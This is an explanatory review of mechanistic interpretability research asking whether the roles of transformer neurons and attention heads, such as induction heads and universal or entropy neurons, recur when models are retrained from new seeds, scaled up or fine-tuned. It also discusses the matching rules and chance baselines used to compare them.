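# How stable are functional roles of model components across seeds, scales and fine-tuning?

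## What is a functional role, and when do two models share one?

Mechanistic interpretability research explains what a neural network does by examining the computations inside it. Much of this work assigns functional roles to parts of the network, such as an attention head that copies names or a neuron that fires on years. A part's functional role is what it does for the model's output, described by the inputs it responds to and the effect it has. Researchers establish a role in one version of a trained model. Developers then retrain the model, enlarge it or fine-tune it (train it further, usually on a narrower set of data), and anyone who relied on the role needs to check whether the new version still has it. The answer depends partly on what counts as "the same role", which researchers define in several conflicting ways.

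### The parts that have roles

Most of the evidence concerns transformers, the architecture of current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position in the text it gives each token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, for how likely that token is to come next. Between input and output the model carries a vector (a list of numbers) for each position, and this vector is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and each layer reads from it and adds its output back. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the vector after layer $\ell$ is a plain sum,

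$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ encodes the token itself and the other terms are the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks in each layer. Because the outputs simply add up, a researcher can take one of them out and watch what the rest of the model does without it.

An attention block contains several attention heads working in parallel, each of which moves information from one position in the text to another. At each position, a head assigns attention weights to the current and earlier positions and adds a weighted mixture of what it reads from them to the residual stream. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block works on one position at a time and consists of neurons. Given the residual-stream vector $x$, a neuron computes an activation $a = \sigma(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x + b)$, where $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function, and adds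 $a\,w_{\text{out}}$ to the stream. The incoming weights determine which inputs the neuron fires on, and the outgoing weights determine how it changes the stream when it fires. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron that lowers the probability of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which in ordinary text are mostly years.

Researchers most often assign roles to heads and neurons, but these are not always the natural units. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which have nothing obvious in common. Many researchers therefore look for features instead. A feature is a direction in activation space, usually a combination of many neurons, that represents one property of the input. A circuit is a subset of components and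 connections that reproduces the model's behaviour on one task.

### The induction head, a role in detail

The induction head has the best-known role in language models. Given the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely to come next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head as one that shows both prefix matching and copying on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where knowledge of English doesn't help. Prefix matching means that the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Copying means that its output raises the logit of the token it attends to. In the example above, the head at the second "cat" attends to "sat" and raises its logit.

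One head cannot do this alone. At the second B, the head must attend to a position whose preceding token was B, but the residual stream at C initially encodes only C. In the small models that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, a previous-token head in the layer below copies information about each token one place forward, so that the position of C also encodes the B before it. The induction head uses this information to attend to C. The two heads form the induction circuit, which a single-layer model never develops because it has no earlier head to copy the information forward.

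An attention pattern is only a hint about a role, because a head may attend to the right place and have no effect on the output. To measure the effect, researchers intervene. In activation patching they run the model on an input, overwrite the output of a component $S$ with a reference value $\tilde h_S$, and let the rest of the computation proceed. The survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, writes the effect as

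$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big),$$

where $f$ is the model and $M$ is a measure of performance, such as the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. The reference value usually comes from a run on an altered input. If it is zero or an average, the operation amounts to removing the component, and researchers speak of ablation.

These interventions can test whether a component is necessary for a behaviour or whether a circuit is sufficient for it. A component is necessary if removing it impairs the behaviour. A circuit is sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is overwritten, and the circuit's faithfulness is the share of performance that survives. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in the behaviour, so even within a single model the assigned roles don't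 fully explain it.

The causal evidence for induction heads is good but uneven. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that ablating just 1% of them substantially reduces few-shot learning, the ability to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. Leaving the heads in place and blocking only their induction pattern reduced performance about as much. This second test is more informative here because it ties the damage to the role and not merely to the loss of a head. Olsson and colleagues, who ran more than 50,000 head ablations, rated their evidence as strong and causal for small models but only correlational for large ones.

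The number of induction heads in a model also depends on the criterion used to identify them. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which researchers pruned heads in ascending order of their copying scores. The model's total copying ability fell almost linearly from the first heads removed, which suggests that nearly every head copies a little. The paper concludes that prefix matching alone picks out induction heads more cleanly. Researchers who use only prefix matching may therefore identify different heads in the same model than those who also require copying.

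### Why components cannot be compared by number

Researchers refer to components by layer and index, so "L4H1" means head 1 in layer 4. A very small network shows why the component with a given label does not have the same role in every copy of an architecture.

Take a network with one input $x$ and two hidden units, each of which multiplies the input by its incoming weight and passes on the result if it is positive (and zero otherwise). The output is the sum of the two activations, each times its outgoing weight. Unit 1 has incoming weight 1 and outgoing weight 3. Unit 2 has incoming weight 2 and outgoing weight −1. For $x = 4$, unit 1 contributes $4 \times 3 = 12$ and unit 2 contributes $8 \times (-1) = -8$, and the output is 4. Now swap the units, each together with both of its weights. Unit 1 contributes −8, unit 2 contributes 12, and the output is still 4. The same holds for every other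 input, because the order of the terms in a sum makes no difference:

$$v_1\,\sigma(w_1 x) + v_2\,\sigma(w_2 x) = v_2\,\sigma(w_2 x) + v_1\,\sigma(w_1 x).$$

A layer of $n$ units has $n!$ such orderings, more than 3.6 million for ten units, and all of them compute the same function. Training does not favor any particular ordering, so the one it reaches depends on the random starting weights.

Attention heads have the same symmetry, since their outputs also add up. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, an essay for general readers, Trott imagines a paper reporting that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of Pythia-14m, a small open model, keep track of noun phrases. If someone retrained the model from another random start, there would be basically no reason to expect the heads with those indices to track noun phrases again. The layer number is less arbitrary, because layers run in a fixed order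 and later ones build on earlier ones. The residual stream is even less constrained than the heads. As Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So we can't use a feature's coordinates in one model to find it in another.

Any comparison of two separately trained models therefore needs a matching rule, a procedure that decides which component of one model to compare with which component of the other. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) were among the first to work through this problem, in *Convergent Learning*. They trained four image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights and reached accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. They then recorded how strongly every unit responded to each of a large set of images, and correlated each unit in one network with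 each unit in the same layer of another.

They paired the units in two ways. One rule matches each unit with its most correlated partner, which several units can share. The other requires one-to-one pairs and maximises their total correlation. The two rules agreed for many units, and the best pairs had correlations near 1, but other units had no partner with a correlation above about 0.3. Agreement was highest in the first layer and lowest in the fourth of the five convolutional layers. Where the rules disagreed, the one-to-one pairs were often much worse. Li and colleagues' explanation was that two networks may represent the same things with different numbers of units. If one network uses six units to cover the variation among human faces and another uses five, the one-to-one rule has to pair the sixth unit with something almost unrelated. They concluded that networks learn common low-dimensional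 subspaces, but that the individual units spanning them differ.

A matching rule alone is not enough, because the best of many candidates always looks better than a typical one. The first layer in that experiment had 96 units, and the highest of 96 correlations will tend to lie above zero even if nothing corresponds. A reader of the figure 0.3 needs to know what chance would have produced. Gurnee and colleagues built such a baseline for language-model neurons. For each neuron $i$ they took the highest correlation $\rho$ with any neuron $j$ of another model $m$. They then mixed the other model's neurons by a random matrix, approximately a rotation, and again took the highest correlation, $\bar\rho$. The mixture holds much the same information but destroys whatever is special about individual neurons. The difference, averaged over the set of other models, is the neuron's excess correlation:

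$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\Big(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}\Big).$$

Other matching rules suit other components. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compares heads by their attention patterns, which record how much each token attends to each other token. These patterns can be compared directly across models that receive the same text. Another method, used in studies of induction heads, is to search each model for heads that meet a fixed criterion, without pairing heads across models. This shows whether a role exists in both models but gives no information about the heads that fail the criterion.

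A high correlation between two components' activations doesn't establish that they share a functional role. Olah and colleagues noted that a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies would fire on many of the same images and correlate highly, although they are importantly different features. Correlation also covers only the input half of a role. Determining a component's effect on the output requires an intervention or an analysis of the outgoing weights.

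### Levels and axes of sameness

Even after the matching is done and the baseline is in place, two models can be alike in one respect and different in another. Two frameworks try to distinguish these respects.

Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four levels of universality. Functional universality means that two networks, or parts of networks, give the same outputs for the same inputs. Algorithmic universality requires that they compute those outputs by the same steps. Two transformers may both sort strings correctly but use different sorting procedures. Representational universality means that both hold the same information, such as a token's position in the text. Implementation universality, the most concrete level, requires that individual components carry out the same specialised computation in both. Agreement at any level is a matter of degree. Li and colleagues' four classifiers had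 almost the same accuracy, but their individual units matched only partly, so similar performance does not guarantee similar components.

Gurnee and colleagues vary how abstractly they describe a network. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asks which properties of a given mechanism carry over from one model to another. He proposes five axes, by analogy with neuroscientists, who classify brain cells by gene expression, firing behaviour or connections even though no two brains are identical. He uses "functional" for what a component or circuit does, which is closer to the meaning of "functional role" than Gurnee and colleagues' use of it for a network's input-output behaviour. How well the induction head carries over depends on the axis.

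| Axis | What two models would have to share | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Components that meet the same functional criteria | The attention pattern recurs widely; its measured importance varies |
| Position | The same layer, or the same relative depth | Relative depth is similar; the index within a layer is arbitrary |
| Development | Emergence at a similar point in training | Similar trajectories |
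| Relation | The same links to other components | Typically a previous-token head feeds them, but another mechanism exists |
| Configuration | A similar region of weight space | Untested, as far as Trott knows |

Trott considers induction heads a promising case because they do well on four of the five criteria. In his own experiment on previous-token heads, seeds aligned closely in timing but less closely in position.

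Two models can have components with the same function but depend on them to different degrees. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found induction heads in all eight small open models it tested. Their prefix-matching scores ran from 0.869 to 0.978, against about 0.011 for a random head, which is about as clear a recurrence as this literature offers. The paper also compared the loss of copying ability from ablating each model's strongest induction head with the effect of ablating 24 random heads. The effect of ablating the strongest head was significant in OPT-125m, Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m, but weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. The GPT-2 models may spread copying over several heads, so that losing one has little effect, but ablating a single head cannot establish this.

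The relation row has a similar complication. Elhage and colleagues mention a second algorithm, available to models that store each token's position in the residual stream. Such a model can, roughly speaking, look up where the current token occurred before and attend to the next position, without a previous-token head to mark it. Two models might therefore pass the same behavioural test for induction heads using different circuits. The difference would matter a good deal to an auditor who planned to disable copying by ablating the previous-token head, but not to one who only wanted to know whether a model can copy from its context.

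### The universality hypothesis

The universality hypothesis is the expectation that separately trained models develop the same internals. Olah and colleagues gave it its usual form in 2020 as the last of three "speculative claims". The first two are that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and that weights connect them into circuits. The third is that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. They knew this third claim might fail, since they modelled the list on three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the third of which was badly wrong. They described their own evidence as anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors, and units that respond to a boundary between fine detail and blur, in several image models of different design, including models trained on photographs of places instead of objects. These are simple visual features from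 early layers, and Olah and colleagues leave open whether they are typical. They also credit earlier work on "convergent learning", a term from the title of Li and colleagues' paper, but doubt that correlated neurons are enough to prove universality.

Whether the universality hypothesis holds affects how interpretability researchers should spend their time. Olah and colleagues suggested that if it held in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look up each new model's parts in it. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a handful of important models and "hope they stop changing every year". Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argue in *A Toy Model of Universality* that without universality, close study of small models teaches some general principles at best, and the field should put its effort into automated methods that work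 directly on the models people use. If universality holds, a company that releases a new version every few months can check whether its earlier findings still apply instead of starting again.

Chughtai and colleagues also split the hypothesis into strong and weak forms. Strong universality is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality is the claim that there are common underlying principles, which any given model implements through somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. Barez and colleagues define the two slightly differently, with weak universality as convergence on the same algorithms or computational patterns and strong universality as convergence of the internal representations themselves. They judge that recurring attention patterns, features and circuits support the weak form, but that the strong form has less evidence,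 much of it from similarity measures that recent studies have found fragile. Under either definition, if only weak universality holds for a finding, an auditor would know what kind of thing to look for in the next model, but not where it is or whether it takes the same form.

### Which change, and how large

Gurnee and colleagues list ways that models can differ in their properties (such as random seed, size, hyperparameters and architecture), their data (amount, order and content) and their training method, including fine-tuning. For anyone who follows a model through its versions, the changes that matter most are a new seed, longer training, a larger size, a different model family, and fine-tuning.

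The seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the starting weights and often the order of the data. Changing only the seed leaves the architecture, the data and the training method the same. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* asks whether two teams that use the same architecture and data end up with the same attention heads. If a role does not reappear when only the seed changes, it belonged to one run and not to the architecture or the task. The paper gives the example of a model trained on data about a disease. A researcher has no support for reading that model's circuits as an account of the disease itself unless the circuits agree across several random starts.

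Gurnee and colleagues chose seeds for the same reason. They assumed that a new seed is the smallest change and used it to get a rough upper bound on how much similarity to expect under larger changes. The bound is not strict, because Trott points to a hypothesis that bigger models trained on more data converge more closely. If that is right, two large models from different families could in principle agree better than two small ones from different seeds.

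Longer training and fine-tuning also differ from the other changes because neither starts from scratch. A later checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training) or a fine-tuned model inherits its predecessor's weights, so head 1 in layer 4 is a continuation of the old head 1 in layer 4, and comparing heads by index is a sensible place to begin. A model trained from a new seed has no such continuity with the original. A new seed is the mildest test of retraining, but a short round of fine-tuning may well change a model less.

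## Do neurons keep their roles when a model is retrained from another seed?

When a language model is retrained from another seed, only a small minority of its neurons reappear as close counterparts. Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models that differ only in their seeds and reported that 1 to 5% of neurons are universal. It is less clear whether the rest are specific to one training run, because the count depends heavily on the rule used to match neurons.

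### How many neurons recur

Gurnee and colleagues used an open replication of GPT-2 small and medium, with five seeds of each. The small model has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, and the medium one has 24 layers of 4,096. They also tested Pythia-160M, which has as many neurons as GPT-2 small. They ran 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection, through each model and correlated every neuron in one reference model with every neuron in the other four. Storing the activations would have taken 36 petabytes, so they computed the correlations from running sums.

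They scored each neuron by its excess correlation, the measure with the rotated baseline described above. Suppose a neuron's best matches in the four other models have correlations of 0.85, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.80, and its best matches among the rotated neurons reach 0.25, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30. Then

$$\varrho_i = \frac{0.60 + 0.60 + 0.50 + 0.50}{4} = 0.55.$$

This neuron passes the threshold of 0.5 that Gurnee and colleagues chose. If the last two models had no real counterpart to it, with best matches of only 0.35, its score would drop to about 0.34 and it would fail. Neurons that match well in some models but poorly in others seem uncommon. The gap between a neuron's best and worst result across the four models averaged 0.049, or 0.105 for neurons above the threshold. A neuron that recurs in one retrained model therefore tends to recur in the others, usually at a similar depth.

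In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons, or about 1.3%, passed the test for universality (the paper prints 1.23%). The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M but 4.16% in GPT-2 small, which surprised Gurnee and colleagues. GPT-2 small therefore has more universal neurons than the larger GPT-2 medium, roughly 1,530 against 1,253. They suggested that universal neurons may become rarer as models grow, which would fit earlier evidence that larger models have fewer neurons with a good explanation in plain language. They left the question open because they lacked larger models trained from several seeds.

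I doubt that size is the whole explanation, since Pythia-160M is as small as GPT-2 small and has the lower share.

The two models differ in training data, position encoding and use of dropout (randomly silencing parts of the network during training), and any of these might matter. GPT-2 small also has more neurons with similar weights, so its high share may partly come from counting the same few roles several times.

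### What the recurring neurons respond to

To find out what universal neurons do, Gurnee and colleagues inspected many by hand and then wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test gives every token a yes-or-no label $y$, such as whether it contains a digit. The score is the share of the variance in the neuron's activation $v$ that the label accounts for:

$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=0) + \beta\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)},$$

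where $\beta$ is the fraction of tokens labelled yes. A score near 1 means that the label almost determines the activation. The tests and the inspection together produced a partial list of neuron families.

| Family | What the neurons fire on | Where they occur |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | One particular word or part of a word | Mostly the first two layers |
| Alphabet | Tokens for a single letter and, more weakly, tokens that begin with it | A subclass of unigram neurons, found for 18 of 26 letters |
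| Previous-token | A property of the preceding token, such as containing a comma | Most often layers 4 to 6 |
| Position | The position in the text, whatever the token | Layers 0 to 2 |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals, verb forms | Throughout the network |
| Semantic | Topics and contexts, such as places in Canada or medical abstracts | Hard to test automatically, so the list is incomplete |

Many of these neurons have near-duplicates in the same model, including 105 that respond to the marker at the start of a text. Based on their weights, very few are exact copies. Gurnee and colleagues thought it more likely that the duplicates respond similarly to common inputs but differently to rare ones, or that they act as an ensemble whose errors average out. In either case, ablating one neuron may have little effect even if its role matters.

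Universal neurons also have larger weights than others in their layer and a strongly negative input bias, so they fire less often. Their values before the nonlinear function are usually negative and occasionally very positive, as one would expect of a neuron that detects a single uncommon feature. Other neurons' values roughly follow a bell curve, which is consistent with each neuron responding to a mixture of many features.

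In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) tested whether more selective neurons have closer counterparts in other models. They compared each neuron's interpretability score with its highest correlation with any neuron in another model. Neurons with higher scores had closer counterparts in all twelve comparisons among four image models. The relation was weaker among the language models GPT-2, Pythia-70m and TinyLlama, but they tested these on single words, which reveal little about neurons whose responses depend on context.

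### Roles read from the weights

Gurnee and colleagues approximated each neuron's direct effect on the logit of every token in the vocabulary by multiplying the neuron's outgoing weights by the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits. Almost all universal neurons in the later layers belonged to one of three types. Prediction neurons raise the logits of a coherent set of tokens, and suppression neurons lower the logits of such a set. Partition neurons raise the logits of one part of the vocabulary and lower those of the rest, for example separating tokens that begin with a space from those that don't.

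The distribution of these types was very similar in all five GPT-2 medium models. Prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of the network, and suppression neurons outnumbered them in the last layers. Five Pythia models between 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters had largely the same pattern. A similar distribution is a weaker kind of recurrence than a matched pair, since two models could have equally many suppression neurons that suppress different tokens.

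Another role is adjusting the model's confidence. One neuron in the last layer of a GPT-2 medium model had unusually large weights but almost no direct effect on the logits. It acts through layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits. When the neuron adds a large vector in a direction that barely affects the logits directly, the rescaling shrinks everything else. If two candidate tokens have logits of 4 and 2, the first gets 88% of the probability. Halving both logits lowers that to 73% without changing the ranking. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed this neuron at higher values, the entropy of the predictions (their spread over possible tokens) rose much more than it did for 20 random late neurons. They called it an entropy neuron, and found another that writes in nearly the opposite direction and lowers entropy.

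Gurnee and colleagues found a similar pair in GPT-2 small, and *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) extends the analysis to LLaMA2 7B. In GPT-2 small, ablating one entropy neuron while the model processed repeated text reduced entropy by up to 70%. The role appears in models of different sizes and families, but these examples don't show that each entropy neuron has a counterpart in every seed. Gurnee and colleagues also saw cases where raising the neuron's activation lowered entropy, so the mechanism may be more complicated.

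Some neurons can switch attention heads off by increasing their attention to the marker that opens the text. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so even when no token is useful to a head, it has to attend somewhere, and many heads then attend to this marker. For the median head in one GPT-2 medium model, the output from the marker's position was 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens. Removing one layer-4 neuron's contribution to the input of a layer-5 head reduced the head's attention to the marker and increased its output. This is causal evidence for the role, though again from a single seed.

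### When they emerge, and what ablating them does

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five seeds of GPT-2 small through training and measured excess correlation on 5 million tokens at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps (25, 50 and 75% of training). The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% to 5.56% and then 5.71%. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were universal again at a later one. This persistence exceeded 90% in the last two layers and was lowest in layers 2 to 5. Persistence here means that a neuron still has a good counterpart in another seed, though its own firing pattern could in principle have changed.

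Most of these neurons already existed at the first checkpoint, so the study can't show when they emerged. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) examined earlier points in training in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, using pairs of Pythia models trained from different seeds. They counted two neurons as shared if each was the other's best match, with no minimum correlation. Two untrained 160M models shared 97 neurons. They shared 5,192 after 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, 2,905 after 10,000, and about 3,200 from 25,000 onward. Shared neurons thus appear very early in training, and some of the early matches don't last.

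Nandan and colleagues also set the outputs of universal neurons to zero. Loss rose and the predictions changed substantially, most of all when they ablated the first layer's universal neurons. Ablating non-universal neurons had little effect. They concluded that universal neurons are core components of what the model has learned, but the comparison is weak evidence for this. They describe the controls only as non-universal, and in places as all the non-universal neurons. That would be about 94% of the model's neurons, and it is hard to believe that removing them would have so little effect. They also don't report matching the two groups on how active the neurons were or how strongly they wrote to the residual stream. Since universal neurons tend to have large weights, ablating them might do more damage whether or not they recur across seeds.

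Dravid and colleagues used better controls in Pythia-160M. They ablated 2,672 neurons that the model shared with a GPT-2 model, then five random sets of unshared neurons with the same number in each layer. Ablating the shared neurons damaged the model's predictions far more. The number of neurons and their layers therefore can't explain the difference, but the researchers did not match the sets on activity or weight size either.

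### Are the other neurons specific to one run?

The "1 to 5%" figure is doubtful evidence that at least 95% of neurons are idiosyncratic. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no principled cut-off exists, and the figure changes several-fold with the cut-off and the matching rule.

| Study | Model | Criterion | Neurons that recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | Pythia-160M | Excess correlation above 0.5, averaged over four seeds | 1.26% |
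| Gurnee and colleagues | GPT-2 small | The same | 4.16% |
| Nandan and colleagues | GPT-2 small, 300,000 steps | Excess correlation above 0.6 with one other seed | 2.41% |
| Nandan and colleagues | GPT-2 small, 300,000 steps | Above 0.5 | 5.71% |
| Nandan and colleagues | GPT-2 small, 300,000 steps | Above 0.4 | 11.33% |
| Dravid and colleagues | Pythia-160M | Mutual best match with one other seed | 8.6% |
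| Dravid and colleagues | Pythia-410M | The same | 5.3% |

For Pythia-160M, the mutual-best-match rule gives almost seven times the share of matched neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found, but neither number is the true share. Mutual matching accepts weak pairs, but it also leaves some duplicate neurons uncounted when one model has more of them than the other, because each neuron can be paired only once.

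A neuron can also be partly shared. Dravid and colleagues model a neuron's activation as one feature that both networks represent plus a mixture peculiar to each network. Let $s$ be the variance from the shared feature divided by the variance from everything else. If $s$ is the same in both networks and the mixtures are unrelated, the two neurons have a correlation of

$$\rho = \frac{s}{1+s}.$$

A neuron that gets half of its variance from the shared feature has $s = 1$ and a correlation of 0.5 with its counterpart. If the baseline is, say, 0.25, the excess is 0.25, which is below the threshold of 0.5. To pass, the neuron would need $s = 3$, or three quarters of its variance from the shared feature. Many neurons that fail may therefore still have a role that is partly recognizable in another seed, mixed with other roles.

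One role may also be split over several neurons, as Li and colleagues found in image classifiers, and matching each neuron to its single best partner can miss this. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) introduces a matching rule that does not require one-to-one pairs. Under this rule, image networks trained from different seeds aligned significantly better in their original neuron basis than in a rotated one, and the advantage shrank gradually as the rotation increased. Individual neurons therefore carry some reproducible structure beyond what the layer as a whole represents, at least in image models.

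Matching neurons by their activations can also pair neurons with different roles. Two neurons could both respond to years, for example, while one raises the logits of year tokens and the other lowers them. If the models share a vocabulary, one can check a matched pair directly by correlating the two neurons' effects on the logits across all tokens. The published counts use activations alone, so they measure how many neurons have similar firing patterns without establishing that those neurons affect the output in the same way.

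Types of role may recur across models much more widely than individual neurons do. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compares what each neuron reads with what it writes in 12 models from six families, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen. In all of them, neurons in the early-middle layers tend to strengthen the direction they detect, while those in later layers tend to weaken it. An auditor could expect this pattern in a retrained model without knowing which neurons will have which role.

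Larger models have more shared neurons, but these make up a smaller fraction of the total. Dravid and colleagues compared Pythia models trained from different seeds, at sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, and found that the number of shared neurons rises roughly as the total number of neurons to the power 0.68. At that rate, doubling the neurons would give about 1.6 times as many shared ones and cut their fraction of the total by about a fifth. They found similar exponents, between about 0.5 and 0.7, when they compared different model families up to about 30 billion parameters. Looser matching raised the counts but left the exponents in much the same range.

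Their explanation is that a network has room for only a limited number of single-feature neurons, which go to the most important features first. If the importance of the $r$-th feature falls as $r^{-\beta}$ with $\beta > 1$, then under the best allocation, the number of features with their own neurons is proportional to $N^{1/\beta}$ in a network of $N$ neurons. The remaining features share neurons in combinations that differ from run to run. Simulations based on these assumptions reproduced the predicted growth, but Dravid and colleagues have not derived it from how networks train.

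A neuron can be a good unit for analyzing one model even if it doesn't recur in the next. Gurnee and colleagues took their low percentage as further evidence that individual neurons are the wrong unit for analyzing most behaviour, and many researchers prefer features from sparse autoencoders. But when Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits behind subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness, roughly as few as the sparse-autoencoder features they compared. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse partly because they used the MLP block's output, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together. Arora and colleagues did not retrain models from new seeds, so such a circuit may be accurate for one model and still need to be found again in a retrained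 one.

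## Do attention heads keep their roles when a model is retrained from another seed?

Simple kinds of attention head reliably reappear when researchers retrain a model from another seed. Trott found heads that attend to the previous token in all 36 models he examined, and they formed at about the same point in training. Their layer varies, though, and many heads in the middle of a network have no close counterpart in a model trained from another seed. The number is hard to estimate because the most thorough comparison of heads uses a similarity score that can be high for heads that do different things.

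### How to score a head's stability

*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* compares attention heads across seeds in 26 configurations of small GPT-like models. Twenty-four of them combine 2, 4 or 8 layers with 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLP blocks, and with one of two optimizers (the procedures that turn training errors into weight updates). The researchers trained each of these from 50 seeds on 2 billion tokens, mostly web text. The other two configurations are GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, with each optimizer, trained from five seeds each on 9 billion tokens from a different dataset. In total there are 1,210 models, the largest with 124 million parameters.

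The score compares attention patterns. For a prompt $p$, head $h$ of model $m$ produces a matrix $A_h^m(p)$, whose row $i$ lists how much position $i$ attends to itself and to each earlier position. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take a head $h$ in one model, the anchor, and a head $j$ in the same layer of another model. Write each head's matrix as one long vector and compute the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 if the patterns are identical and 0 if they don't overlap at all.
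2. Average this cosine over 100 prompts.
3. Do the same for every head $j$ in that layer and keep the highest average.
4. Average these best matches over all the other models with the same configuration.

With $N$ models and a prompt set $P$, the stability of head $h$ is therefore

$$S_h^{(m)} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m}\;\max_{j}\;\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\cos\!\big(A_h^m(p),\,A_j^n(p)\big).$$

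Suppose a layer has three heads in each model. An anchor head in the first model has average cosines of 0.55, 0.80 and 0.60 with the heads in the second model, and 0.50, 0.65 and 0.90 with those in the third. Its best matches are 0.80 and 0.90, so its stability is their mean, 0.85.

The matching rule lets two anchor heads share a partner, which avoids the forced, nearly meaningless pairs that Li and colleagues got from one-to-one matching. The reported results for each configuration come from a single anchor model, so GPT-2 small has only four comparisons, all involving that model.

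### The dip in the middle layers

Stability was high in the first layers, fell towards the middle and partly recovered near the output. In the 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer and MLP blocks, it was about 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5. Across the 8- and 12-layer configurations, the least stable layer was 40 to 80% of the way through the network. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. The 12-layer models also had more training data from another source, so the 2-, 4- and 8-layer models give the clearest evidence on the effect of depth.

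Heads shifting by a layer or two can't explain much of the dip in middle-layer scores. When each head could match any head in the other model, the scores rose only slightly and the dip remained. Most best matches still came from the same layer or a nearby one, but those of middle-layer heads were spread more widely over the neighbouring layers, so some of these heads may have moved. The residual stream agreed better across seeds than the heads did.

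Longer prompts lowered the scores sharply. The researchers took 20 texts of 50 words and cut each to 40, 30, 20, 10 and 5 words, to vary the length while keeping the content the same. They suggest that a longer text gives tokens more ways to interact and heads more ways to differ.

Part of this decline is arithmetic. The first token of a text can attend only to itself, so every head has the same first row in its attention matrix. A head that always attends to the previous token and one that always attends to the current token differ in every other row, but the shared first row gives them a cosine similarity of $1/n$ on a text of $n$ tokens, which is 0.20 for five tokens and 0.02 for fifty. Short prompts therefore make heads look more alike than they are, and a stability figure means little unless the prompt length is also reported.

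### What a high score can hide

A larger version of the same problem affects prompts of any length. Many heads rest most of their attention on the first token, a habit that researchers call an attention sink. Take one row of attention over three tokens. Head A has the weights (0.9, 0.1, 0) and head B has (0.9, 0, 0.1). The cosine is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.9}{0.9^2 + 0.1^2} = \frac{0.81}{0.82} \approx 0.988,$$

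although A looks for the second token and B for the third. Without the first token, the cosine would be 0.

Real sinks are strong enough for this to matter. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, ran 300 inputs of 40 tokens through the original GPT-2 small. Tokens in the second half of the input gave the first position 0.563 of their attention on average, over all heads in layers 4 to 11. If two heads both did this and had nothing else in common, their cosine would be 0.62 if each gave the remaining 0.437 to one token the other ignores, and 0.94 if each spread it evenly over ten such tokens. The least stable layer in the 8-layer example scored 0.70, which is within that range, though those 8-layer models may have weaker sinks than GPT-2.

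Choosing the best match inflates the score further. Suppose the cosines between unrelated heads in a layer average 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The best of 8 would then average about 0.64, the best of 16 about 0.68, and the best of all 64 heads in an 8-layer model about 0.73, even if no head has a true counterpart.

*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* addresses only part of this. It attributes the slightly higher scores of the any-layer comparison to the larger number of candidate heads. The number of candidates can't produce the dip, because every layer within a model has the same number of heads. But the paper reports no chance baseline comparable to the rotated neurons of Gurnee and colleagues, and no score that excludes the first token, so an absolute value such as 0.70 is hard to interpret.

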